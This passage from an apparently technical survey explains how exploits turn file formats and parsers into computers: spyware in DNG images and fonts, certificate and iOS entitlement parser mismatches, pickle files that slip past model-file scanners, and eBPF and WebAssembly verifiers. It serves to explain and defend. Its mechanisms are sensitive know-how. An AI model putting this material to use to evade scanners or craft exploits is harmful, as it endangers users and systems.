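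One kind of operation adds a number to the pixels in a column. Colour images consist of several planes, usually red, green and blue. The decoder did not check whether the plane named in the operation existed, so an operation on plane 5,125 of a three-plane image changed memory outside the image. The attackers used this to increase the image's recorded size, much as FORCEDENTRY had increased the page's height. Other operations then also accepted positions beyond the image's edge.

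The attack used table lookups instead of building logic gates. DNG has an operation, intended for adjusting brightness, that replaces each pixel value with an entry from a table of 65,536 values. The attackers applied it to memory that contained part of an address, which turned that part into the corresponding part of another address without their knowing either address. They filled the tables with entries for seven versions of the decoder, so the same file could work on different phones. Dolan's mov programs make choices in a similar way, by loading from a table instead of comparing and jumping.

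Using the privileges of a Samsung service that scans the user's photos and videos, the finished program ran a command and installed spyware. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, named the spyware LANDFALL. Project Zero says the DNG specification and its implementation provide the machine. The user may have had to tap once to download the file, since WhatsApp is not meant to download images from unknown senders automatically.

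Samsung's fix in April 2025 corrected a faulty sum and added the missing check on the planes, but left the operations in place. Project Zero calls the bug shallow and thinks ordinary automated testing could have found it. Limiting the number of operations would also have blocked this file with little inconvenience to photographers, though a later attack might work with fewer.

Unit 42 found LANDFALL while looking for a different attack on iPhones that also used DNG images. Apple fixed the flaw used in the iPhone attack in August 2025. Quarkslab analyzed Apple's patch and concluded that the flaw was another write outside the reserved memory. Intruder's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025) places it in the code that decompresses lossless JPEG data. One cannot tell from the flaw alone whether the attackers computed with image operations, as on Samsung phones, or learned the addresses separately, as in BLASTPASS.

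### The languages inside fonts

PDFs usually include the fonts they need, and so do many web pages. Font formats contain more programming languages than most image formats do. The table compares these languages with PDF's calculator functions.

| Language | Purpose | Can it repeat steps? | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF calculator functions | Converting colours, shaping printed dots | No | A stack |
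| Type 2 charstrings | Drawing the outlines of letters | No loops, but subroutines | A stack and 32 cells |
| TrueType instructions | Fitting outlines to the pixel grid | Yes, by jumping backwards | A stack and as many cells as the font declares |
| OpenType substitution | Choosing the shapes for a text | Within limits set by the software | The line of text itself |
| WebAssembly shaping | Any kind of text layout | Yes | The program's own memory |

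A TrueType font stores each letter as curves, and in small text, rounding the curves to whole pixels can make one leg of an "n" thicker than the other. To correct this, the font's designer can add a program of TrueType instructions that moves points of the outline to line up with the pixels, a process known as hinting. The instruction language has arithmetic, functions and conditional jumps, so with unlimited memory it would be Turing complete. FreeType, a widely used open-source font library, stops programs that run for too many steps.

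Charstrings, which come from PostScript fonts, are programs that describe a character's outline through commands to move, draw a line or draw a curve. The Type 2 version also has arithmetic, storage cells and an operator that selects one of two values, though few fonts ever needed them. The makers of the OpenType standard removed these features when they revised the format in 2016, a rare case of designers taking computing power out of an established format.

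In 2015 Mateusz Jurczyk of Project Zero described a flaw in a charstring interpreter whose code Adobe Reader and the Windows kernel shared. An obsolete operator could move the interpreter's stack pointer outside the stack. The font's ordinary arithmetic operators then worked on other parts of memory, and Jurczyk used them to calculate addresses and assemble the rest of the exploit. FORCEDENTRY, six years later, also used a bug to gain access to memory and documented operators to do the arithmetic. On Windows the font program also ran inside the kernel, with far more privileges than it needed to draw letters.

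OpenType substitution works on a whole line of text. A shaper, the software that lays out text, starts with one glyph (letter shape) per character and applies the font's replacement rules. A simple rule replaces "f" and "i" with a joined form. Rules can also depend on neighbouring glyphs and on earlier replacements, a feature that Arabic and many South Asian scripts require.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes these rules as suspiciously close to tag systems, which also rewrite strings. It lists fonts that colour program code, draw small charts from numbers and contain a complete adventure game. Another font, ZawDecode, detects which of the two incompatible Burmese encodings in use a text is written in, with a claimed accuracy of 85%. These examples do not establish Turing completeness, since some shapers do not allow rules to call themselves and others limit how deeply calls can nest.

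Those limits also make some scripts hard to typeset well. In 2023 HarfBuzz, the shaper in Chrome, Firefox and Android, gained an experimental alternative that lets a font include its own layout program in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers also run. In 2024 Søren Fuglede Jørgensen published llama.ttf, a font that contains a small language model and the code to run it. When a user types the beginning of a story and then a row of exclamation marks, the font displays the model's continuation in place of the exclamation marks.

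HarfBuzz's developers deliberately put a general-purpose interpreter into the shaper, so its computing power is not accidental. HarfBuzz leaves the feature out unless someone chooses to include it. The program in the font receives text and returns glyphs. It cannot access files or the network, but it controls what the reader sees. With llama.ttf, the stored text still consists of exclamation marks, so a filter that inspects the characters would miss the story on the screen. Ordinary substitution rules can also make the displayed text differ from the stored text, on a smaller scale.

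### Flaws in font interpreters

A published specification may not describe everything that an interpreter accepts. In December 2023, researchers at the security company Kaspersky explained how Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had reached the iPhones of Kaspersky's own staff, began with an iMessage attachment. The attachment exploited a flaw in a TrueType instruction called ADJUST. This instruction existed only in Apple's software and had been there since the early 1990s, but Apple had never documented it. Apple has since removed it.

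A recognizer that accepted only documented instructions would have rejected the font while barely affecting legitimate ones. Such a recognizer is hard to write because a TrueType program can calculate how far to jump, so it can land among bytes that the recognizer has read as data and run them as instructions. The recognizer would have to forbid calculated jumps or work out every possible destination. It could also discard the hinting, but small text would then look worse on some screens.

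Fonts can cause harm without running a program. On 28 September 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics that attackers may already have used against specific people. According to The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026), researchers at the security firm Calif found the cause by comparing the library before and after the fix, and triggered the flaw with a PDF whose embedded TrueType font had extremely large coordinates.

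CoreGraphics converts each coordinate to a 32-bit number before drawing a letter. When a coordinate was too large, one function used the largest number available, while another cut off the excess digits, which can turn a huge number into a small one. Because the results differed, CoreGraphics calculated too narrow a frame for the letter, reserved too little memory, and wrote outside it. Calif could make it overwrite two neighbouring 16-bit values and had some control over the result, but did not turn this into a working attack. Calif also did not have the original attackers' file, so it is unknown whether that file used a font's instructions, or anything else in the PDF, to compute.

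Meta's security team had reported the flaw, so Calif also compared two recent versions of WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The newer one inspects the fonts inside PDF attachments before a more complicated program draws them. If a font is malformed, or if WhatsApp cannot decode or verify it, the app assigns the file a high risk score and stops processing it automatically. Calif treats this change as circumstantial evidence that WhatsApp may have delivered the attack, but does not test the idea in its published analysis.

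Chrome's developers chose to replace FreeType, which is written in C, where a wrong length or position can silently overwrite other data. In March 2025 Meta disclosed another FreeType flaw of this kind, which attackers may have used. When FreeType processed a letter built from several parts, a calculation could wrap round to a small number, so that FreeType reserved too little memory. Since version 133, released in February 2025, Chrome has used Skrifa for all web fonts on Android, Linux and ChromeOS. Skrifa is a font library written in Rust, which normally checks every access to a list or array. On Windows and macOS, Chrome mostly uses the operating system's font code, with Skrifa for formats the system does not support.

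Skrifa still runs TrueType instructions and charstrings, so a font can compute as much as before, but a mistake in the code is likely to have a different result. If two Rust functions disagreed about an oversized coordinate, as Apple's functions did, they could still reserve too little memory. However, the first write outside that memory would normally crash the program before the font could use its arithmetic on the data there. Rust lets programmers bypass its checks in marked sections of code, so this protection depends on those sections being correct.

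## Parsers that disagree and components that combine

The font flaw that Apple fixed in September 2026 arose because two functions in one library converted the same coordinate differently. Whole programs can disagree in the same way. A parser differential is a case in which two programs read the same input differently, and it can defeat a checker that has no memory errors and applies its rules correctly. FORCEDENTRY's fake GIF relied on a related mismatch, since its name and its contents indicated different formats. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, name parser differentials as one of two common patterns in input-handling bugs. (The other is a check too weak to guarantee what the program assumes about its input.)

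Suppose a company lets an untrusted assistant program request payments in a simple text format. A checker approves any request for up to 100 euros, and a payment program then carries it out. One day this message arrives:

```
payee=Ada  amount=20  amount=9000
```

The checker reads the first amount, 20, and approves the message. The payment program goes through the fields from left to right and stores each value under its name, so 9000 replaces 20 and Ada receives 9,000 euros. Both programs correctly handle every message with a single amount, but the format's designer never specified what a second amount means.

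Let c(x) be the amount the checker reads in message x, and d(x) the amount the payment program reads. The checker ensures that c(x) is at most 100, but the company needs d(x) to be at most 100. The check is only reliable if the two readings agree on every message it approves. The company could reject messages with repeated fields. It could also have the checker write a new message from the values it read and forward that instead of the original. Rewriting the message would also prevent disagreements nobody has anticipated, provided both programs read the checker's plain messages the same way.

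Such faults are hard to find because the components "may individually appear bug-free", Ali and Smith write in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. They add that parsing code is often difficult to separate from the rest of a program.

### Certificates with several names

When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. A certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The authority and the browser therefore have to read the same name from the same bytes. In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) looked for certificate requests in which the two would read different names.

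The name in a certificate is a list of fields, such as country, organisation and Common Name. The Common Name holds the domain and is the only field the authority must verify. But the list can contain several Common Names. Suppose the owner of shop.example requests a certificate with the Common Names shop.example, bank.example and *, in that order, where the asterisk stands for any domain.

| Software in 2009 | Common Names it used | Domains it read |
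|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's simplest function | The first | shop.example |
| Internet Explorer | All, except very broad wildcards | shop.example and bank.example |
| Firefox | The last | Every domain |

An authority that used OpenSSL's simplest function would check only shop.example, then sign a certificate that Firefox accepted for any site. OpenSSL's documentation explained how to go through all the names, but Kaminsky and colleagues found six open-source programs that used the simple function, including Wget and OpenLDAP, and inferred that some authorities might use it too.

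It is hard to say which program was wrong. Kaminsky and colleagues thought accepting every Common Name was probably correct, since they knew of no rule limiting a certificate to one. Internet Explorer did roughly that and was still vulnerable, because its safety depended on what the certificate authority had checked.

The programs could also disagree about where a name ends. Certificates store the length of each piece of text, so a name can contain a zero byte, which marks the end of text in the C language. If a name consisted of bank.example, a zero byte and .shop.example, an authority that read all of it would ask the owner of shop.example for approval. Internet Explorer and Firefox stopped at the zero byte and read only bank.example.

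Parsers even disagreed about which fields were Common Names. Certificates identify each type of field by a series of numbers, each of which can be any size. A Common Name is 2.5.4.3. Internet Explorer kept only 64 bits of each number, so it read 2<sup>64</sup> + 3 as 3 and took 2.5.4.(2<sup>64</sup> + 3) for a Common Name. OpenSSL can handle integers of any size and treated the same field as an unknown type. Authorities ignore unknown fields because they cannot verify most of a name anyway, so they could miss a domain in such a field and the browser could still accept it. Internet Explorer also accepted a 3 with extra zeros in front. A recognizer that required the shortest form of each number would reject the extra zeros but not 2<sup>64</sup> + 3, which is already in its shortest form, so the parser also needs a size limit or larger integers.

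In *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, Sassaman (2011) wrote that the main affected parties had fixed most of the encoding problems before the team presented them at a 2009 conference, but was convinced that more remained.

### Hidden permissions on the iPhone

iPhone apps normally run with few permissions. An app can carry a list of extra ones, called entitlements, in its signature, and iOS has more than a thousand kinds. Apple itself signs the apps in its store, but developers can sign apps for their own devices. For these, Apple supplies a signed profile of the entitlements it allows, and a background program compares the app's list with the profile before the app may run.

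The lists are in an XML-based format called a property list. Siguza (2020), in *Psychic Paper*, reports that iOS had at least four parsers for this format. The background program used one and the kernel used another. The parsers agreed on valid files but not always on slightly invalid ones.

The best-known example depends on comments, which parsers are supposed to skip. A comment starts with `<!--` and ends with `-->`. The checking program's parser moved forward one character too few after the start, so it could count one hyphen as part of both the start and the end.

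| Text in the file | Checking program | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| `<!--->` | A complete comment | A comment starts |
| `<!-->` | A comment starts | The comment ends |
| List of entitlements | Skipped | Read |
| `<!-- -->` | The comment ends | A complete comment |

The checking program missed the forbidden entitlements, and the kernel then granted them all. The app could read and change any file available to the phone's ordinary user account. It did not gain administrator rights or control of the kernel, but Siguza notes that it could now reach far more code that might contain further flaws.

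Siguza writes that no particular piece of code contained the bug. This slightly understates the fault in one parser, which counted a hyphen twice. But correcting that mistake would not have been enough, because Siguza also lists three other malformed files that the parsers read differently.

The flaw went unfixed for more than three years after Siguza discovered it. According to Siguza, Apple fixed it in 2020 by adding another parser to both the kernel and the checking program. iOS then compared the new parser's result with those of the two older ones and stopped the app if they differed. This comparison works even if nobody knows where the parsers disagree. However, the comparison Siguza describes leaves out the parser in the libxpc library, which also read entitlements, so a difference affecting only that parser could have remained.

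### Model files and their scanners

Python programs can save almost any object in a format called pickle, which is popular for sharing machine-learning models. A pickle file is a program for a small virtual machine. Its instructions put values on a stack, store them in numbered slots and assemble them into objects. They run in order, without branches, so pickle's control flow is about as limited as that of PDF's calculator functions. But some instructions can import a Python function and call it, so loading a file can run any command that the user could.

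Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle files from untrusted sources, but many people do. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) cites a study which found that monthly downloads of pickle-based models from the sharing site Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Hugging Face uses scanners that inspect the files without running them and warn users about suspicious ones.

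Pickle has no official specification. Python comes with two loaders, one written in Python and a faster one in C, and a disassembler, which lists a file's instructions without running them. Every public scanner that Applegate and Kellas know of relies on the disassembler. If the disassembler fails on a file that a loader accepts, the scanner may miss what the file does. Attackers have already uploaded models to Hugging Face that exploit this.

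PickleFuzzer, which Applegate and Kellas presented at LangSec's workshop in May 2026, searches for such differences automatically. They had no specification to consult, so they wrote a grammar for pickle by studying the three implementations. The tool uses the grammar to generate random valid programs, normally of up to 20 instructions, and runs each one through all three implementations. It replaces imported functions with harmless stand-ins that are the same for every implementation. It then checks whether only some implementations report an error. For the two loaders, it also compares everything left in memory at the end.

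In a week, the tool recorded more than 42 million programs that caused disagreements, which represented 13 distinct discrepancies. A 12-hour run with larger inputs found one more. Thirteen of the 14 discrepancies concerned errors. In the other, the C loader could store "true" where the Python loader stored 1.

Applegate and Kellas classify four discrepancies as critical because attackers can use them to get malicious files past scanners. In one, the loaders accepted hexadecimal numbers but the disassembler accepted only decimal ones. In another, the disassembler rejected files that filled the same storage slot twice, and in a third, it did not support certain text encodings. Python's developers had fixed these three by the time the paper appeared, but not the fourth.

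To test the hexadecimal discrepancy, Applegate and Kellas made a file that ran a harmless command and gave it to a scanner called picklescan. The scanner printed an error, but its summary listed no infected files. Both loaders then ran the command. This test covered only one scanner, though others use the same disassembler. Cisco, which built its own pickle fuzzer, reports that ModelScan, Fickling and picklescan had several similar problems. How a scanner handles errors matters as much as the discrepancy, since a scanner that blocked every file it could not read would have stopped the test file.

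PickleFuzzer would miss a more dangerous kind of disagreement, in which the disassembler reads a file without reporting an error but lists different instructions from those the loader runs, much as the iOS parsers found different entitlements. The tool can only check whether the disassembler reports an error, because the disassembler does not execute anything.

An experienced reviewer also found 14 discrepancies in about 60 hours of manual work, ten of them the same as PickleFuzzer's. One of the four that only the reviewer found, involving text with a stated length of more than two gigabytes, could also help a file evade scanners. PickleFuzzer made all its discoveries within the first ten minutes of its two runs. Applegate and Kellas acknowledge that this may mean it finds shallow bugs and then stops making progress.

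### Proving that two parsers agree

Testing can reveal differences between parsers but cannot prove that none remain. One could try to prove that two parsers agree by comparing their grammars, but equivalence is undecidable for context-free grammars in general.

The reason is the halting problem. A string can record a Turing machine's complete run on some input by listing its state and tape after every step. For any machine and input, one can construct a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete, correct record of a run that halts. Such a grammar exists because a false record needs only one mistake, and a nondeterministic stack machine can guess where the mistake is and check it. If the machine never halts, there is no record to exclude, and the grammar generates all strings. A procedure that could decide whether this grammar is equivalent to one that generates all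 strings would therefore solve the halting problem.

The argument fails for deterministic context-free grammars, because their stack machines have at most one possible move at each step. In 1997 Géraud Sénizergues proved that a procedure for comparing these grammars exists, which had been an open question for about thirty years. The known upper bounds on its running time are enormous, so the result does not give a practical test for every format in this class, which includes the messages of O'Connor's agent language.

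Finite automata are much easier to compare. LangSec (2024) lists a talk about ParDiff, a tool that extracts finite-state machines from two implementations of a network protocol and looks for differences between them. Its developers tested it on 14 protocols and found 41 logical bugs. The extraction is a weak point of any such method, because if the automata leave something out, a proof about them may not hold for the real parsers.

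These theorems concern which strings a grammar generates, not what a program does with them. The payment checker and the payment program could accept the same messages and still read different amounts. The iOS parsers likewise both accepted the file with the hidden entitlements. To rule out such cases, one must prove that c(x) = d(x) for every accepted message x. This is easy to decide for rules as simple as "take the first amount" and "take the last amount". But if the programs then interpret the fields with ordinary code, Rice's theorem applies, and no procedure can decide in general whether they reach the same result. Even two programs that share a parser can disagree, for example if one reads an amount of 100 as euros and the other reads it as cents.

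### Computing with software updates

Components can also produce unintended behaviour when they all read their input the same way. Fedora and several other Linux systems install software with a package manager called RPM. Each package's metadata lists the other packages it needs, complements or conflicts with. In *Weird Machines in Package Managers*, presented in May 2024, Ali, Locasto and Smith used this metadata to run Rule 110.

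Each cell in each row has its own package, and the cell is 1 if the package is installed and 0 if it is not. In each package for the next row, a "supplements" entry tells RPM to add the package if at least one of the three nearest cells in the previous row is 1. "Conflicts" entries block it if all three cells are 1, or if only the left one is. RPM silently skips a blocked package and continues with the others, so each update computes one row. Many computers update automatically, which provides the loop.

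The repository, the server that supplies the packages, has to create a new set for every row but only needs to track the step number and the two ends of the pattern. Ali and colleagues accumulated more than 25,000 packages on a test machine overnight without making it unstable.

Their claim of Turing completeness has a gap, because they start from a finite pattern surrounded by 0s, whereas Cook's proof requires patterns that repeat forever on both sides. The repository could perhaps add these patterns piece by piece at the ends of the row, but the published construction does not do this.

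The danger is also limited. Ali and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a repository's metadata but not the software in its packages, an assumption they call "perhaps contrived". Like the tables in executable files, the metadata would mainly help an attacker hide a computation. The attacker would also learn the result, because the computer requests its selected packages from the attacker's server. An analyst who examined only RPM's dependency rules would find no loop, because the repetition comes from the update schedule and the new rows come from the repository.

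### Text that loses its label

Workflow platforms connect web forms, databases, email and AI models. Users write short expressions that insert data from one step into the next, and the platform evaluates these expressions as code. *Weird Machine Compositors*, the September 2026 paper on processing stages that together form a weird machine, examines n8n, a platform that more than 230,000 organisations use.

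The paper's main example of composition is a public form with a page that thanks visitors by name. The platform evaluated this page twice. The first pass inserted the visitor's answer as plain text. The second pass searched the resulting page for expressions and evaluated any it found. A visitor without an account could therefore enter an expression instead of a name, and the second pass would run it.

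Each pass was reasonable on its own. During the first, the platform could distinguish the visitor's text from the workflow author's. The finished page did not record the difference, so the second pass trusted both equally. *Weird Machine Compositors* calls this "trust laundering" and describes longer chains, in which text from a form passes through several steps and eventually directs an action that uses the company's stored passwords.

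n8n also restricted what an expression could do, but the paper reports several ways around the restrictions. The expressions ran in the same process as the key to all stored passwords, so anyone who escaped the restrictions could obtain the passwords too. Better restrictions alone would not have solved the problem with the form, because even a harmless-looking expression could reveal data from the workflow. In February 2026 n8n removed the second pass, which turned out to be unnecessary.

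The evidence for this mechanism is strong, because the researchers identify both passes in the code and n8n's repair removed one of them. The evidence for their broader claim, that blocklists of dangerous expressions are "unfixable", is weaker. It comes mainly from three patched vulnerabilities in one platform, and the researchers work for a security company, Pillar Security. They count 47 types of JavaScript syntax that n8n's restrictions did not handle, but they confirm an attack with only one and rate 31 as low risk. They say in one section that they have not individually tested the other 46, but in another they describe using a language model to generate tests for every type.

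The paper recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Such a list is not sufficient either, because the paper's table of failures includes an evaluator that used one. The researchers accept that an attacker might escape through permitted syntax, and they also recommend running expressions in a separate process that cannot reach the passwords.

The paper emphasises AI, but both stages in its example of composition are ordinary expression evaluators with predictable behaviour. The paper leaves open whether a language model processing text between two stages would create new weaknesses of this kind.

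## Verifiers of untrusted code in Java, WebAssembly and eBPF

n8n tried to make strangers' expressions safe by forbidding some kinds of syntax. Systems that use Java, WebAssembly or eBPF accept whole programs from strangers and rely on a verifier, which inspects each program before it runs and rejects what it cannot show to be safe. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect check, so each of these verifiers tests a stricter property that it can decide, and also rejects some harmless programs.

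The Java, WebAssembly and eBPF verifiers inspect bytecode, instructions for an imaginary processor, before other software interprets it or compiles it into machine code. This check protects the computer only if the bytecode rules forbid harmful behavior, the verifier enforces those rules, and the interpreter or compiler follows them. Researchers have found errors in the rules, the verifiers, and the interpreters or compilers.

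### Java's types

Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995 with a browser that could download and run small programs called applets. A Java method keeps its values in numbered local variables and on a stack. Some values are numbers and others are references, which are in effect addresses of objects in memory. An applet that could pass off a number of its choice as a reference could reach any memory the browser could. Yellin, in *Low Level Security in Java*, describes how Sun's software scans downloaded code before running it. The verifier works out the type of every value at every step:

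| Instruction | Effect | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| aload_1 | Push the reference in local variable 1 | reference |
| iconst_4 | Push the number 4 | reference, integer |
| iadd | Add the top two integers | Rejected, since one is a reference |

When two paths through a method meet, the verifier combines the type information from each. If local variable 2 holds an integer on one path and a reference on the other, later code may not use it as either. The stack must have the same height on both paths. A loop can bring new information back to instructions the verifier has already examined, so it repeats the analysis until the information stops changing.

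Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) pointed out in *Java Security* that verifying bytecode is much harder than checking source code, where a checker can work out the type of an expression from its parts. They also found that the rules for bytecode were looser than those for the Java language.

The most serious difference concerned class loaders, the objects that decide which class a name refers to. Applets were not supposed to create one, so the class loader's constructor (the code that sets up a new object) threw an exception if an applet had called it. A class derived from the class loader had to call this constructor first, and the Java language did not let it catch the exception. The bytecode verifier did, so an applet could catch the exception and keep a working class loader.

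With its own class loader, the applet could make one class name refer to two different classes. Suppose classes A and B both refer to a class called C, but the loader gives them different versions of C, in which the same field has different types. When A creates a C object and passes it to B, B treats the field as the wrong type. The verifier accepts each class, but together they break the type system. This let Dean and colleagues read and change any object's variables, including private ones, and call any method.

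David Hopwood found another difference between the Java language and compiled programs. The language forbids package names that start with a dot, and Sun's software replaced dots with slashes to find the matching file. But a compiled program could contain a name that already started with a slash, which let it make the software load code from anywhere on the disk and trust it as local. An applet could put the code on the disk beforehand through Netscape's cache.

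Dean and colleagues also described a leak that type safety did not prevent, because it involved no type error. An applet could encode information in the domain names it looked up, and the lookups would reach a server the attacker controlled. HotJava, Sun's browser, permitted these lookups even if the user had selected "no network access".

Sun's verifier also failed to enforce some of its own rules. In 1997, researchers in the Kimera project at the University of Washington tested it systematically with the help of their own verifier. Their list, *Security Flaws in SUN JDK 1.1.1 and 1.0.2*, warns that some of the flaws could give an applet control of the user's computer. According to *Securing Java*, one flaw from this period let applets store a 64-bit number in place of a reference, and another let a method take more arguments than its declared local variables could hold. *Java Virtual Machine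 Security Flaw Revealed* (Clark, April 1999) reported that Karsten Sohr at the University of Marburg had found circumstances in which the verifier skipped some checks.

### Formal rules and stack maps

Dean and colleagues noted that nobody could prove the verifier correct, because Java's type system had no formal description. In 1998 Raymie Stata and Martín Abadi formally described a type system for a small part of the bytecode language and proved it sound. They focused on subroutines, pieces of code that a method can jump to from several places and that return to where the jump came from. Compilers used subroutines for Java's "finally" blocks, which must run however the preceding code ends.

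Subroutines are hard to check because a local variable might hold an integer at one call and a reference at another. If the verifier combined the two types as it usually does, neither caller could use the variable afterwards, even if the subroutine never touched it. Stata and Abadi's rules let untouched variables keep the type they had at each call.

Later that year, Stephen Freund and John Mitchell formalised the rules for new objects. Java bytecode creates an object before it runs the constructor, and usually copies the reference in between. When the constructor runs, the verifier has to mark every copy as ready for use. Sun's verifier identified the copies by the instruction that created the object. But a method could call a subroutine twice, so that one instruction in the subroutine created two objects. After the constructor ran for one of them, the verifier marked both as ready.

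In *Type safety in the JVM*, Coglio and Goldberg (2001) reported more flaws in Sun's verifier, which they found while writing formal specifications. The flaws again involved class loaders that gave misleading meanings to class names, a problem Dean and colleagues had described five years earlier.

Sun then simplified the checking. Since Java 6, released in 2006, compilers have been able to add stack maps to a program, which are tables that list the types of the local variables and stack entries at each point where execution paths may meet. The verifier goes through the code once and checks that every path arrives with types that fit the table. The tables don't have to be trusted, because the verifier rejects the program if an entry is wrong. Java 7 made stack maps compulsory for new class files and banned subroutines in those files.

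Stack maps also make checking time more predictable. *A Denial of Service Attack on the Java Bytecode Verifier* (Gal, Probst and Franz, 2003) had described correct programs that the older algorithm took excessively long to check. But Java kept that algorithm for older class files, so an attacker could still choose the old format.

### WebAssembly's blocks

Unrestricted jumps have long been a security problem. Dean and colleagues describe an early attempt to make a secure subset of Fortran that failed because its implementers overlooked the consequences of one instruction, which jumps to a location held in a variable.

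WebAssembly, which browsers have run since 2017, organizes code into nested blocks and loops. A branch can only go to the end of a block or the start of a loop that surrounds it. Each block declares the types of the values it leaves on the stack, so the checker can look up these types wherever paths meet and needs only one pass. The following code produces 7 if its input is not 0, and 9 otherwise. The type i32 is a 32-bit integer.

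| Instruction | Effect | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| block (result i32) | Open a block that must leave one integer | None |
| i32.const 7 | Push 7 | i32 |
| local.get 0 | Push the input | i32, i32 |
| br_if 0 | Remove the input and leave the block if it is not 0 | i32 |
| drop | Remove the 7 | None |
| i32.const 9 | Push 9 | i32 |
| end | Close the block | i32 |

The checker confirms at the branch and at the end that the stack holds one integer, as the block declared. Without the "drop", two integers would remain at the end and the checker would reject the code.

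Memory addresses in WebAssembly are ordinary integers, so the type check does not restrict them. Each program, called a module, normally has its own memory, numbered from 0, and every access must pass a bounds check at run time. Return addresses are stored outside this memory, so a buffer overflow inside the module cannot overwrite them.

Unlike Java, WebAssembly had a formal specification from the start. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018), Conrad Watt translated the specification's rules into a form that Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, could read. Watt proved that a well-typed program never reaches a state for which the rules provide no next step. Work on the proof exposed several errors in the official specification, including in the rules for returning from functions and for calling functions that the host program supplies, and the editors made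 corrections.

*CT-Wasm* (2018) later reused about 8,600 lines of Watt's model and extended the soundness proof to a version of the language that protects secrets in cryptographic code. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) reports that the working group requires a formal specification for every addition to the language. Editors used to write the different versions of the specification by hand, so errors could enter each one. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) presents a tool that generates all the versions from a single checked source.

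### Errors behind a sound type system

Watt's proof concerns WebAssembly's rules, but processors run the machine code that a compiler produces from a module. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports 12 security flaws in Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly outside browsers. Two were critical and could let a module access memory outside its own. Six of the 12 were in Wasmtime's two compilers.

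One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift, the older compiler. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971*, the machine code could calculate one address for the bounds check and a different one for the memory access. A module could pass the check with a valid address and then read or write the host program's memory. The payment checker had the same kind of fault when it read a different amount than the payment program did, but here a single compiler produced both readings. The flaw affected only 64-bit memories on ARM processors, and hosts with the default protections against speculative execution were safe, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*.

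Researchers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions, but nobody had updated their model for version 32 of Wasmtime, which introduced the error. When the developers updated the model, verification detected the error.

The team had discovered 11 of the 12 flaws during a three-week search with language models. Several AI agents examined the code, and the system tried to reproduce each suspected flaw. The search found nearly three times as many flaws as were announced for Wasmtime in 2025, although new ones stopped appearing after the second week. Three of the flaws involved invalid text passed between modules, but earlier automated tests had only checked that valid text arrived correctly. The project also had no continuous automated testing on ARM processors, though the developers do not know whether it would have found the flaws there.

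A module can also do harm without accessing anything outside its own memory. In *Everything Old is New Again* (2020), Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel examined C programs compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly's memory lacked protections that C programs have when compiled to native code, such as random memory addresses and read-only areas. A buffer overflow in a module could therefore overwrite even text that the programmer had declared constant.

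In one demonstration, a web page used a flawed image library compiled to WebAssembly. A crafted image caused an overflow that turned some of the page's text into a script, which the page then ran. The module stayed within its own memory throughout, but the page trusted the text that the module supplied. The review *WebAssembly and Security* (2024) lists later work on protecting memory inside modules, such as VMCanary.

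### Ranges and known bits in eBPF

eBPF lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what the system is doing. The kernel usually compiles these programs and runs them without any further sandbox. WebAssembly checks addresses while a module runs, but the eBPF verifier has to prove in advance that every memory access will stay within an allowed area. It does this by tracking which values each register could hold:

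| Step in the program | What the verifier concludes |
|---|---|
| Load a byte from a network packet into r1 | r1 is between 0 and 255 |
| Exit if r1 is greater than 15 | r1 is between 0 and 15 |
| Add r1 to the address of a 16-byte table | The result is the address of a byte in the table |
| Read one byte from that address | The access is safe |

Without the test in the second step, the verifier would reject the program, even if every packet that ever arrived contained a small number.

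The verifier also tracks individual bits, recording each as 0, 1 or unknown. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page gives the example of multiplying an unknown byte by 14. The result is at most 3,570, and its last bit must be 0 because 14 is even. Such facts help the verifier check that an address is properly aligned.

*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains how the verifier combines these descriptions. For each register, the verifier keeps the known bits and four ranges, which are signed and unsigned ranges for the full 64 bits and for the lower 32 bits. If the bits are 01x0, where x is unknown, the number is 4 or 6, so the verifier can narrow a range of 2 to 6 down to 4 to 6.

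The verifier loses some information when it combines a bit pattern with a range. The pattern 1x0x allows 8, 9, 12 and 13, and only 12 and 13 fall within a range of 10 to 14. The verifier compares only the outer limits and arrives at 10 to 13. This is sound because the result still includes every possible value, but it may lead the verifier to reject a safe program.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects for a related reason. The program writes one record into an 800-byte space and then a second record into the remaining space. If the first record takes n bytes, the second can take at most 800 − n, so the total never exceeds 800. But the verifier stores a separate range for each number. It records only that n and 800 − n each lie between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the total could reach 1,600. Newer proposals allow such a program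 to include a proof of its own safety.

### Limits on loops, length and users

The eBPF verifier follows each path through a program separately. If it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, approved state covers, it can skip the rest of that path. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives a limit of one million instructions for the whole analysis, counting each visit to an instruction separately. A program gets 512 bytes of stack.

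Early versions of the eBPF verifier rejected all loops. Since Linux 5.3 (2019), it has accepted a loop if it can follow every iteration within the limit. This avoids the halting problem because the verifier also rejects programs that would eventually stop but take too long to follow. According to *Did you know?* (2023), unprivileged users also face an older limit of 4,096 instructions per program.

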